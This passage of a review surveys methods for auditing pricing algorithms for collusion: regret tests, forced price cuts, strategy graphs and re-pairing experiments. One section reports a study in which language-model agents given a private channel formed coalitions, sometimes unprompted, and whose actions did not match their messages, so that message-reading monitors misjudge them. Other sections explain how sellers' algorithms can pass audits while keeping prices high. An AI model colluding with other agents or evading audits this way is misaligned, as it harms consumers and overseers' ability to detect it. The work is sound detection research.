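The authority chooses a regret threshold $r$ and an error probability $\alpha$. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most $r$ passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A seller whose plausible regret is at least $2r$ fails with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Sellers between these cases have no guaranteed result. The auditor adds a margin of error to the estimated regret and passes the seller only if the total is at most $2r$, so a seller with too little data fails.

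The guarantees hold once the number of periods reaches

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar{p}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar{p}$ is the highest price and $\underline{\pi}$ is the smallest probability the seller gives to any price.

Suppose the auditor knows that the sellers choosing between 2 and 3 have zero cost, and each seller now posts its less usual price 10 percent of the time. The sellers that usually post 2 have a regret of 0.095, all of it from the random prices, and those that usually post 3 have a regret of 0.495. A threshold of 0.1 separates the two groups, but the formula requires 4.4 million periods for a 5 percent error probability. If the sellers set a new price every minute, that would take more than eight years. Halving the threshold would quadruple the number of periods.

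This much data is sufficient, but an auditor might manage with less. Even so, Hartline, Wang and Zhang, who refined the audit in 2025, consider it better suited to online markets with very frequent transactions.

### Prices the seller never posts

Many good pricing algorithms would fail the 2024 audit because they never post some prices. A shop might charge 2.99 but never 3.00, for example. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the requirement to try every price. For a price the seller never posted, the auditor assumes the largest demand consistent with the record. Since customers don't buy more when the price rises, demand at 3.00 can be no higher than at 2.99, so the assumption adds at most a cent per sale to the shop's regret. The highest regret consistent with a seller's record is called its pessimistic regret.

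The new rule helps less when the gaps between prices are large. If both sellers in the first example always post 2, the auditor can't tell from one seller's log how much it would have sold at 3. The pessimistic assumption is that it would have sold as much as at 2, which makes its regret 0.5. The sellers that always post 3 have the same pessimistic regret, because the auditor must assume that a seller posting 2 would have won every buyer. Without some variation in prices, the method can't clear the competitive pair.

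Sellers can sometimes avoid logging probabilities too. If an algorithm changes its behaviour slowly enough, the auditor can estimate the probabilities from how often the algorithm posted each price over a period. Hartline and colleagues do not yet have a test for whether an algorithm changes slowly enough.

Both versions of the audit test one record, not the algorithm that produced it. A seller might toss a coin once to choose between a colluding and a competing algorithm. It passes if it runs the competing one. Hartline and colleagues prove that no auditor can reliably estimate the regret of the whole procedure from a single record, however long.

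### A high price with a plausible cost

The refined audit can still miss high prices if the auditor knows little about costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers could charge from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and competitive prices would have been 0.50 and 0.55. In most of the 100 runs, each lasting a million periods, the sellers settled at 0.60 and 0.65.

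The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the threshold were 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would flag the seller, but one who had to allow for costs up to 0.3 would not. The seller could avoid being flagged without lying, because its algorithm used the true cost and still settled on prices that would suit a seller with higher costs. Hartline and colleagues conclude that an authority may have to investigate which costs are reasonable in the market. It could also require software suppliers to log the costs their clients enter.

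Here they compared the estimates directly with the threshold. The formal guarantee would need far more data. Its formula gives roughly 600 trillion periods at an error probability of 5 percent, because the sellers had 19 possible prices and chose one at random in only 1 percent of periods.

The simulation also shows why failing the audit is weak evidence of coordination. The agents had no memory of past prices, so they could not punish each other. An auditor who knew their costs would still have failed them for prices that came from inaccurate profit estimates. Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers who optimise badly can fail without colluding, but argue that good algorithms are readily available, so a seller that wants to make a profit has no reasonable business purpose for using a bad one.

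### Tests that use less data

An auditor who assumes more can work with much shorter records. In *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, Hespanhol and Aswani (2020) assume that competing firms usually price close to equilibrium and occasionally miss by a lot. The regulator sees the prices and a shock to demand, such as a change in the weather, and finds the demand parameters that minimize the firms' total distance from equilibrium. It then tests whether the remaining gaps follow an expected distribution, which is exponential in their simulations.

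The test statistic is the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of the gaps and the exponential curve that fits them best. If it exceeds a cutoff, the regulator rejects competition. Hespanhol and Aswani ran one simulation for each sample size:

| Observations | 10 | 20 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 0.317 | 0.206 | 0.089 | 0.022 |
| Firms maximising joint profit | 0.261 | 0.263 | 0.301 | 0.335 |
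| Cutoff | 0.325 | 0.234 | 0.150 | 0.047 |

The test missed the colluding firms with ten observations but detected them with twenty or more. It never rejected the competing firms. Small samples are enough because the regulator already knows the form of demand and the type of distribution, and the firms in the model have no production costs.

The test also depends only on the shape of the distribution, because the regulator estimates the average gap from the same data. With 500 observations, the average gap was about 0.05 for the competing firms and 3.3 for the colluding ones, but this difference does not affect the result. Colluding firms with very large gaps could pass if the gaps followed an exponential curve, and competing firms could fail if their mistakes followed a different one. Hespanhol and Aswani stress that a rejection is not proof of collusion.

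Procurement auctions provide better data for a regret test because the auditor often has every firm's bids and can work out who would have won if a firm had bid differently. *Robust screens for noncompetitive bidding in procurement auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) uses this to test whether any beliefs the firms might reasonably have held would make their bids competitive. According to Hartline and colleagues, the screens let a firm's cost differ from one contract to the next, and they consider only alternative bids that change all the firm's bids by the same proportion.

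Some bidding patterns look suspicious whatever the firm's costs. In an invented case, a firm wins 40 contracts at \$100,000 each, and the next-lowest bid is always at least 3 percent higher. If the firm had raised all its bids by 2 percent, it would have won the same contracts and earned \$80,000 more, whatever the work cost. A ring whose other members submit high phantom bids could leave such gaps. Assuming higher costs can explain why a seller didn't undercut its rival, but not why this firm didn't bid higher. Chassang and Ortner have since proposed attaching a "pricing wrapper" to an algorithm, a program that monitors it and ensures that the two together have no regret.

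### Regret in teams of language models

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies regret to agents built from language models, though in cooperative tasks rather than markets. The agents transfer hospital patients, divide up software repairs or schedule meetings. They exchange messages, then each chooses its actions once. The researchers know the reward for every combination of actions, so they can calculate each agent's regret exactly.

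They compare a suspected coalition with the rest of the team. The coalition's advantage is

$$\text{advantage} = \bar{\delta}_{\text{others}} - \bar{\delta}_{\text{coalition}}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is a group's average regret. If the coalition's members could each have gained 0.1 by acting differently and the others could each have gained 0.3, the advantage is 0.2.

Regret has the opposite meaning in a pricing audit. Sellers that keep prices high have high regret, because each gives up the profit it could make by undercutting the others. A successful coalition in a team has lower regret than the rest of the team, because its members have already secured the best assignments.

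In the main experiment, two agents received a private channel that the others couldn't read. In one condition they had only their ordinary cooperative instructions, and in another the researchers told them to maximise their combined reward. Nakamura and colleagues compared both with teams that had only a public channel. They also had GPT-5.4 rate the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The experiment covered 19 models:

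| Change from teams without a private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition's advantage rose | 11 models (57.89%) | 15 models (78.95%) |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 models (10.53%) | 15 models (78.95%) |

Nakamura and colleagues describe the first column as a sign that models may collude without being told to. The count of 11 is weak evidence by itself, because it includes any increase, however small. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about a third of the time, and 15 or more would rise about 1 percent of the time.

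The agents' actions often did not match their messages. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but did not carry out the plan. An auditor who read only the messages would have overestimated how much these agents colluded, and would have missed coalitions that gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages.

The method would need major changes for a pricing audit. The researchers knew in advance which agents might form a coalition, and each task ended after one round of actions, so no agent could punish another in a later round. They also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of giving two agents more opportunity to communicate.

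### High prices between agents with low regret

The main objection to clearing sellers on their regret is that low regret and high prices can coexist. The sellers that repeat 2, 2, 4 are an example with ordinary regret, but someone chose their prices by hand. Hartline and colleagues prove that the same can happen with common learning algorithms. In their construction, one seller uses a "mean-based" algorithm, which almost always posts one of the prices that would have earned the most so far. The other seller can steer it into high prices for a constant share of all periods. Both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and their ordinary regret still shrinks to zero.

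Private information creates another loophole. In an example from *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 earns 0.178 per buyer. Charging everyone the best single price, about 0.52, would earn it 0.177, so seller 1 has no ordinary regret. But it would earn 0.191 if it kept the discount and replaced 0.66 with 0.60, so a test for calibrated regret would catch it.

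The defenders reply that an audit should require low calibrated regret from every seller. This excludes both cases, because sellers can't all have vanishing calibrated regret while their prices stay above every correlated equilibrium. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* gives an example in which one seller has vanishing calibrated regret but market prices are still high because of how its rival behaves. Hartline and colleagues answer that the rival would have calibrated regret and fail the audit. An authority that audits only one seller could therefore clear it correctly and learn little about whether the market is competitive.

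Simulations suggest that the weakness of ordinary regret doesn't always appear in practice. In a 2026 study, Bichler and colleagues tested all 28 pairings of seven learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller wins every buyer. After ten million periods, 25 of the markets were competitive, including every pairing of Exp3 and FTRL, which are designed to keep ordinary regret low however rivals behave. Prices stayed high in the other three: UCB against itself, UCB against the reinforcement-learning method PPO, and PPO against an algorithm that responds to a running forecast of its rival's price.

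Those were also the only three markets where the sellers' combined gain from each changing its price alone exceeded 5 percent of monopoly profit. A regret-like measure therefore identified exactly the markets with high prices, though the researchers knew cost and demand. But regret can take a long time to vanish. When neither seller could calculate what other prices would have earned, the markets took a median of 600,000 periods to become competitive, and buyers could pay high prices in the meantime.

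## What does a rival's answer to a price cut prove?

The regret calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so it can't separate the two made-up pairs that charge 1.81. An auditor can tell them apart only by seeing what happens after one agent cuts its price. A pair that has settled may never make such a cut on its own, so a deviation test forces one.

### How the test works

The auditor lets two agents with frozen policies settle, then overrides firm A's price for one period. The usual choice is A's best response to firm B's current price, because that cut earns A the most at once. From the next period on, both firms follow their own rules again. The auditor records both prices until they settle and adds up the difference the cut made to A's profit:

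$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{\,t-1}\left(\pi_t^{\text{cut}} - \pi_t^{\text{no cut}}\right)$$

If $G$ is negative, the cut did not pay.

Calvano and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 trained pairs in their 2020 experiment. On average, B lowered its price after the cut, A kept its own price low, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The cut reduced A's discounted profit in more than 95 percent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 percent. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned a reward–punishment scheme, with a short price war and a gradual return to the high price. They never observed grim trigger, in which one cut leads to permanently low prices. Agents that experiment during training keep making accidental cuts, so a pair using grim trigger would have been stuck at low prices.

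Other findings supported this reading. After a small cut, both agents then cut much further, which is hard to explain if prices were only drifting back to their earlier level. High prices also largely disappeared when punishment was impossible or pointless. Agents without memory priced close to the competitive level, and lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the profit-based index from over 80 percent to 16 percent.

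### Following a cut without punishing it

A firm that cares only about this period's profit will also follow a price cut part of the way. Suppose B, in the standard market, raises its price by a tiny amount. It earns that much more from each customer it keeps, and its share of customers is $q$. But it loses customers at a rate of $q(1-q)/\mu$, and each of them was worth $p-c$. At B's best price the gain and the loss cancel out:

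$$q = (p-c)\,\frac{q(1-q)}{\mu} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = c + \frac{\mu}{1-q}$$

When A cuts its price, it takes customers from B, which lowers $q$ and therefore B's best price. If A cuts its price from 1.81 to 1.62, B's best price falls from 1.62 to 1.54, and the share of customers it would sell to at that price falls from 60 to 53 percent. B's best price falls by this 0.08 even if B is not trying to punish anyone, so only a response that goes beyond this baseline can count as punishment.

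The 2020 experiment mostly fails to clear this bar. When both agents settled on the same price, the most common one was 1.78. From there B's average price after a cut was about 1.54, however deep A's cut had been:

| A's forced price | B's best response to it | B's average price in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | 1.59 | about 1.54 |
| 1.66 | 1.55 | about 1.54 |
| 1.58 | 1.52 | about 1.54 |
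| 1.51 | 1.49 | about 1.54 |
| 1.43 | 1.46 | about 1.54 |

The agents could change their prices only in steps of 0.04, so B's response was clearly harsher than the baseline only after the smallest cut, and it was milder after the deepest cuts. The baseline can't explain why the prices were high to begin with. Firms that maximise current profit would not stay at 1.78, and after a cut they would fall to 1.47 and stay there. The case for punishment therefore rests on the return to the high price and on A's loss.

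Even these can occur in a competitive market. Suppose both firms have a unit cost of 1.39 instead of 1, which makes 1.81 the Nash price, and each always charges its best response to the other's last price. The auditor forces A down to 1.62 in period 1:

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 1.81 | 1.62 | 1.81 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Firm B | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

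B follows the cut, both prices return to their earlier levels, and A loses profit overall. But the cut would have lowered A's profit even if B had not reacted, because 1.62 is too low a price for a firm with such high costs. A's profit drops from 0.170 to 0.136 in the period of the cut. An auditor has to know enough about costs to check that the cut would have raised profit if the rival had kept its price, as a cut would have in the 2020 experiment, where the cost was 1.

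### Genuine or spurious?

By 2023 other researchers had found Q-learning agents that charged high prices although they had no memory or cared only about current profit. Calvano and colleagues used the deviation test to distinguish such agents from collusive ones. In the simpler market of their 2023 study, agents that began with tables of inflated profit estimates kept prices high even when the discount factor was close to zero. When the researchers forced one of these agents to cut its price, no rival punished the cut. Agents that explored at random priced competitively when they were impatient, but when they were patient they earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit and punished price cuts. Calvano and colleagues classed only these patient agents as genuinely collusive.

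The deviation test gave different results for agents that charged high prices for different reasons, as an auditor would want. It did so in a market where the researchers already knew which agents could not be colluding. Critics then questioned what a positive result means.

The first problem, reported in Epivent and Lambin's *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (2024), was that an aggressive price war followed when one agent raised its price, just as it did after a cut. A human cartel has no obvious reason to punish a member for charging more. Epivent and Lambin also found agents that settled on outcomes worse than the Nash outcome and punished departures from them, which protects no joint gain. In a conference abstract, Lambin goes further, calling the apparent punishment schemes spurious and attributing the high prices to the agents learning simultaneously.

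In their 2023 study, Calvano and colleagues replied to an earlier draft by pointing out that grim trigger, which economists regard as a standard collusive strategy, also punishes a partner that raises its price. Win-stay-lose-shift, the strategy behind the made-up pair that enforces 1.81, does the same. The most successful Q-learning agents in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), which used a simpler market, also learned win-stay-lose-shift. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour is admissible in equilibrium. So a price war after a price rise doesn't rule out enforcement, though Calvano and colleagues admit that they find such price wars puzzling.

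### The same pattern from a lopsided pair

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the game to two prices, the monopoly price (cooperation) and the Nash price (defection). With so few prices they could list every rule and construct a counterexample by hand:

| Last period | A cooperates next? | B cooperates next? |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Yes | Yes |
| Only A defected | No | No |
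| Only B defected | Yes | Yes |
| Both defected | Yes | Yes |

If the auditor forces A to defect once, both firms defect in the next period and then both cooperate again. A gains 0.030 and then loses 0.115, so the cut doesn't pay unless A heavily discounts the future. This is the pattern from the 2020 experiment, but the two rules are not an equilibrium, because B could defect in every period and A would never react.

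The test correctly detected that B's rule punishes A, but that is only half of an enforcement scheme. An auditor who forced a cut only on A would have mistaken it for a whole one. Forcing a cut on B as well would have shown that this pair lacked the other half. Den Boer and colleagues also want auditors to force permanent price cuts and rises.

When they trained 1,000 pairs on the two-price game, about 43 percent ended in an equilibrium with a punishing rule, nearly always win-stay-lose-shift. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so many of the high prices came from pairs that were not in a collusive equilibrium. They acknowledge that the results could differ in the game with 15 prices.

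A firm can also deviate by replacing its software. Den Boer and colleagues let Q-learning compete with Exp3, one of the low-regret algorithms from the pricing simulations of Bichler and colleagues. At a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning firms each had a profit-based index of 0.49, calculated from discounted profit. If one of them switched to Exp3, its index rose to 0.62 and the other's fell to 0.26. The 2026 published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that firms would have to synchronise their algorithms so closely that this would suggest an explicit cartel agreement. This argument addresses whether firms would choose Q-learning, but doesn't establish what the trained agents are doing.

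### An audit of 1,024 pairs

The most thorough examination of the trained agents is the 2026 audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. They first repeated the 2020 test on their 1,024 frozen pairs and found the same pattern. After a forced cut, B's price fell in 1,013 pairs, on average by 0.30, from 1.775 to about 1.47. A best-responding firm would charge 1.53, so these agents lowered their price further than a best response would. Den Boer and colleagues had worried that the 2020 averages might hide many pairs that behaved quite differently, and these counts largely remove that concern.

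In 1,006 pairs (98 percent), prices then returned to their old level, or to the same cycle if the pair had been cycling between prices. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92 percent). On average, A gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced A to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, B responded by cutting its price to an average of about 1.51, and prices recovered as before. A best-responding firm would have charged about 1.66.

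Their explanation starts from the 225 price pairs in the agents' tables. Once learning is off, each price pair leads to exactly one next pair, so an auditor can trace the path from any starting point. Because there are finitely many price pairs, every path must end in an attractor, which is either a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of agents, all 225 price pairs led to the same attractor, so prices had to return to it after any change the auditor forced.

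Calvano and colleagues had noticed this in 2020, when prices in 92 percent of their sessions returned to their long-run levels from every possible state. They took this as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation after any disruption, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think it means that the return can't show why the agents came back.

The control was 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random numbers and subjected to the same forced cuts. These untrained pairs returned to their earlier prices 70 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for trained pairs in the same trial. The untrained pairs took 14 periods on average to return, and the trained pairs took five. An auditor who counts a return as evidence of punishment would therefore be wrong about most agents that behave at random.

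But a single attractor doesn't show that enforcement is absent. The made-up pair that enforces 1.81 also has only one, because every mismatch leads to 1.47 and then back to 1.81.

Two of the audit's other tests have similar limits. One compared each agent's reaction to its rival's last price with the best-response curve and found a weak average correlation of 0.18. But a punishing rule need not follow that curve, and the made-up pair's rule doesn't. In the other test, the agents faced a scripted opponent that began by cooperating and used grim trigger. Of the 2,048 agents, 77 percent undercut it within four periods and set off a permanent price war. A frozen agent can't learn that its new opponent punishes, so this result mainly shows how narrow its training was. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also built punishing rules by hand in tables of the same size, which shows the agents could have represented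 such rules.

Narrow training may also explain some of the drop in price. As exploration fades, the agents stop visiting most states, and their table entries for those states go stale. Some of these entries date from when the rival was still choosing prices almost at random, and den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against a random rival is about 1.58. An agent that falls back on old entries after any surprise would therefore cut its price whether the rival's price had gone up or down. The actual drops were larger than this, so stale entries can't fully explain them.

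### The best possible deviation

The standard test makes A cut its price once and then return to its old rule, but a firm that wanted to exploit B would plan its later prices too. The audit's strongest evidence against enforcement concerns these alternative pricing plans.

In an invented example, A always charges 1.81. B also charges 1.81, except that it charges 1.66 for one period after A has undercut its usual price. It then goes back to 1.81 whatever A does. Over two periods, with a discount factor of 0.95, A can earn:

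| A's prices | B's prices | A's profits | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81, 1.81 | 1.81, 1.81 | 0.328, 0.328 | 0.640 |
| 1.62, 1.81 | 1.81, 1.66 | 0.368, 0.246 | 0.602 |
| 1.62, 1.55 | 1.81, 1.66 | 0.368, 0.304 | 0.657 |

The deviation test covers only the second row and finds that the cut doesn't pay. In the third row, A also prices sensibly during the punishment, and the cut does pay. A would earn 2.6 percent more by repeating these two prices forever than by staying at 1.81.

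Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the best plan for every agent with dynamic programming, a method that works out the value of each situation from the values of the situations it can lead to. B's policy is frozen, so its next price is a known function $f(s)$ of the last price pair $s$. If A charges $p$, it earns $\pi(p, f(s))$ and the next situation is the pair $(p, f(s))$. The most A can earn from $s$ onwards is therefore

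$$V(s) = \max_{p}\Big[\pi\big(p, f(s)\big) + \delta\, V\big(p, f(s)\big)\Big]$$

A standard way to solve this is to start with a guess for each of the 225 values. The computer then calculates the bracket for each of the 15 prices in every state, takes the largest result in each state as that state's new value, and repeats until the values stop changing. A's best plan is to charge the price with the largest bracket in each state, and this plan takes all of B's reactions into account.

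The best plan earned on average 17.5 percent more than the agent's actual behaviour, and at most 94 percent more. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair. For comparison, an agent in a pair at 1.78 would gain only 10 percent by undercutting a partner that never reacted. Many of the best plans probably steer the partner into states where it charges more than usual, though some large gains may come from pairs in which one agent was earning much less than the other.

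*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) describes a case where longer plans also matter. Its algorithms learned schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions. After an agent deviates, its own rule makes it charge less profitable prices, which Courthoud calls self-punishment. A one-period test would show that deviating loses money, but a firm facing such a rival could rewrite its own rule and undercut forever without the rival responding.

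These results seem to contradict the 2020 experiment. Calvano and colleagues reported that both agents played a best response on the observed path in about half of their sessions, and that the average shortfall was only 0.2 percent. They concluded that there was little scope for exploiting the agents "no matter how smart the opponent is". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the 2020 calculation let an agent improve one choice on the path and then continue with its old rule, as in the second row of the example. The 2020 article is ambiguous on this point. Calvano and colleagues describe a comparison with the best response to the rival's strategy, but they also say the calculation requires only linear equations, which fits continuing with the old rule better than searching for the best plan.

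Differences in training explain part of the gap. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed two million steps, while the 2020 agents trained until their rules had been stable for 100,000 periods. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs by the 2020 stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent, though five pairs is a very small sample. They have published the tables for all their pairs, so other researchers could run both calculations on the same agents.

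### Pairing agents that have never met

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired agents from different training runs, with learning turned off. In 2,000 random pairings, the price-based index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It was about as low (0.14) when both agents came from pairs with the same long-run price, so differences in long-run price don't explain the fall. The agents lacked a shared way to return to that price after a mismatch.

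In 2020, Calvano and colleagues paired their trained agents with new partners and left learning on. The profit-based index dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then rose again as the agents adapted, in less than a tenth of the original training time. In 2022, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn ran the test with learning off and attributed the collapse to overfitting, meaning that each agent had adapted too closely to its training partner to cope with another.

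Lopes de Moraes and De Losso infer that high prices are a convention between two particular agents, not a strategy that either would use with a different rival. Their re-pairing experiment supports this, but it is weak evidence against coordination, which by definition depends on how two rules fit together. Two members of different human cartels might also fail to keep prices high if they were paired and couldn't talk. Re-pairing is more useful for predicting what happens when a new competitor enters the market.

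### What a claim of enforcement has to show

After this dispute, a price war following one forced cut is not enough. An auditor who claims that agents enforce a high price should be able to show that:

- the cut would have paid if the rival had not reacted;
- the rival's response went beyond its best response to the cut;
- the cut loses money whichever agent makes it, and longer plans lose money too;
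- the response differs from that of a control, such as random tables or agents retrained to be myopic.

For agents too complex for dynamic programming, an auditor could train a new agent to exploit the frozen one. If the new agent found no profitable plan, that would prove less than an exact calculation would. The audit did not vary the discount factor, so it does not explain why patient agents charge high prices and impatient ones mostly don't, even though both can have tables of the same size. That difference remains the best argument for interpreting a rival's answer to a price cut as punishment.

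An agent that enforces high prices could still react to changes other than price cuts and fail to keep prices high with unfamiliar rivals, so neither test should be required. It is also unreasonable to require an exact best response. The standard Q-learning agents leave a large gain unclaimed, but to claim it, a firm would need its rival's complete Q-table or would have to find the right plan by trial and error in a live market. The obvious experiment, a single price cut, loses money in 92 percent of pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the agents' reactions may deter this kind of cut. That could be enough to keep prices high for a long time, even if the agents never learned to enforce them.

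## What can be learned by querying or retraining the algorithm?

A forced price cut shows how two agents respond from one starting point. An authority that can query both agents' frozen policies can map their responses from every starting point, without seeing the code or the training data. Eschenbaum and Meylahn call this map a strategy graph and look for signs of punishment in its shape.

### Drawing the graph

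Each node in the graph is a situation the agents could be in. If they remember only last period's prices, a node is a pair of prices. A single arrow leads from each node to the pair that the two policies would choose next. Following the arrows eventually leads to an attractor.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn's main example is the standard market with only three prices: the Nash price of 1.47, the monopoly price of 1.93 and the midpoint, 1.70. That gives nine price pairs and so nine nodes. These are the arrows in two of the game's equilibria:

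| Last period's prices | Next prices, competitive equilibrium | Next prices, collusive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1.93 | Both 1.47 | Both 1.93 |
| Both 1.47 | Both 1.47 | Both 1.93 |
| Any of the other seven pairs | Both 1.47 | Both 1.47 |

In the competitive equilibrium, every node leads directly to the low price. In the collusive equilibrium, both firms charge 1.93 until one of them charges a different price. Both then charge 1.47 for one period before returning to 1.93. A firm that cut its price to 1.70 would earn 0.072 more in that period and 0.115 less in the next, so the cut doesn't pay if the firm is patient.

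Two measures capture the difference. Maximum betweenness looks for a bottleneck. For each node $v$ outside the attractor $A$, the auditor counts the nodes whose path to the attractor passes through $v$, including $v$ itself, and takes the largest count:

$$B_{\max} = \max_{v \notin A}\ \big|\{u : v \text{ lies on the path from } u \text{ to } A\}\big|$$

Attractor in-degree is the average number of arrows that lead directly into a node of the attractor:

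$$D_A = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} d(a)$$

where $d(a)$ is the number of arrows into node $a$. If the graph has several attractors, Eschenbaum and Meylahn use the one that the most nodes lead to.

The competitive graph has a maximum betweenness of 1 and an in-degree of 9. In the collusive graph, eight paths pass through the punishment node and only two arrows enter the attractor, one of which comes from the attractor itself. Neither measure uses price levels, costs or demand.

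The graph also distinguishes the two made-up pairs that charge 1.81, which price records and regret could not do. If the pair that always charges 1.81 chooses from 15 prices, all 225 arrows lead straight to the attractor and the maximum betweenness is 1. With the same number of prices, the pair that punishes mismatched prices has 15 arrows entering the attractor, and 211 of the 224 other nodes have paths through the punishment node.

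### How well the shape tracks high prices

Eschenbaum and Meylahn first calculated the measures for all 101 equilibria of the three-price game (averages, with ranges in brackets):

| Main outcome | Equilibria | Maximum betweenness | Attractor in-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 28 | 1 (always) | 6.75 (5–9) |
| Both charge 1.70 | 48 | 5.33 (3–8) | 4.33 (2–7) |
| Both charge 1.93 | 25 | 7.52 (5–8) | 2.48 (2–5) |

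Learned rules are messier, so they also trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with 15 prices. At the usual discount factor of 0.95, none of the pairs ended at competitive profits. To get a range of outcomes, the researchers varied the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.95, which raised the average profit-based index from 0.20 to 0.65. They then repeated the exercise with Decentralized Q-learning, a variant that provably reaches an equilibrium in some kinds of games, and with agents re-paired with partners from other training runs. These are the correlations with the profit-based index:

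| Policies | Maximum betweenness | Attractor in-degree |
|---|---|---|
| 101 known equilibria | +0.94 | −0.83 |
| 1,800 Q-learning pairs | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| 600 Decentralized Q-learning pairs | +0.66 | −0.41 |
| 500 original and 500 re-paired pairs together | +0.69 | −0.60 |
| The 500 re-paired pairs alone | +0.06 | −0.46 |

A measure with a correlation of 0.67 accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in the index. The link is clearest among patient agents. In runs with a discount factor of 0.95 and an index above 0.8, the median maximum betweenness was 223 out of a possible 224.

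The last row shows how false alarms can arise. Re-paired agents mostly priced competitively, with an average index of 0.14, but on average 89 of their 224 possible paths still ran through one node because each agent had kept its half of the old structure.

### Bottlenecks without punishment

Ordinary competition can also create bottlenecks. Once two paths in a strategy graph meet, they never separate, so long paths tend to collect at a few nodes. Suppose two firms choose from Eschenbaum and Meylahn's 15 prices, and each charges the best response to the other's last price. They end up at the Nash price, and neither punishes the other. But only nine of the 225 nodes lead there in one step, and 82 paths pass through a single node, where one firm charges the Nash price and the other charges the next price up. By in-degree, these two firms look more collusive than the pair that enforces a price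 of 1.81.

The auditor could correct this mistake using the prices it already has from querying the policies. The bottleneck lies below the long-run price in the pair that enforces 1.81 and above it in the competing pair.

Untrained responses are harder to deal with because most of the graph consists of situations that Q-learning agents stopped visiting during training, and paths can merge there by chance. An auditor should therefore compare a suspicious graph with graphs of random tables, like those that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used as a control. Eschenbaum and Meylahn acknowledge that a bottleneck may be an arbitrary response in a rarely visited state or the result of an operational constraint. They give no cutoff above which a graph counts as collusive, and propose the measures as a first screen that could direct an authority to particular states.

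The measures also miss permanent punishment, which protects a hidden collusive price in 27 of the 28 equilibria in the competitive group. In these equilibria, the high price is an isolated attractor, while most nodes lead to the competitive one. Switching to the attractor with the highest price doesn't help, because no punishment path leads back to it. When the researchers tried this, the correlation for maximum betweenness fell to almost zero. The Q-learning agents rarely learned permanent punishment, but a programmer could write a rule that uses it.

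The size of the graph is another obstacle. If $n$ firms choose from $m$ prices and remember $l$ periods, the graph has $m^{nl}$ nodes. With 15 prices, three firms and two remembered periods, that is 11.4 million nodes. An auditor could query a sample of them, but might miss the transitions that form a bottleneck.

Large tables are difficult for the agents too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices from 15 to 200, and so the number of states from 225 to 40,000, without more training. The average price-based index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Eschenbaum and Meylahn expect real pricing programs to use a more compact summary of the past, which an auditor could query instead. The auditor would still have to confirm that the firm uses the policy being queried. If that policy chooses prices at random or keeps learning, a single arrow per node no longer describes it.

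### Adding price levels

Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe a related audit from Zhou's *Beyond price traces* (2026). The audit also starts from frozen policies, but it combines the graph with checks on the price record and classifies each attractor by its price and by how many states lead to it.

An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), sets out a scoring system of this kind. It places each attractor's average price between the Nash and monopoly prices, takes the excess over a threshold and weights it by the attractor's share of the states. In the simplest version, the score would be

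$$\text{risk} = \sum_k w_k \max(0,\ e_k - \tau)$$

where $w_k$ is the share of states that lead to attractor $k$, $e_k$ is its price-based index and $\tau$ is the threshold. If 80 percent of states lead to a price of 1.81, the rest lead to the Nash price and the threshold is 0.25, the score is $0.8 \times (0.75 - 0.25) = 0.40$.

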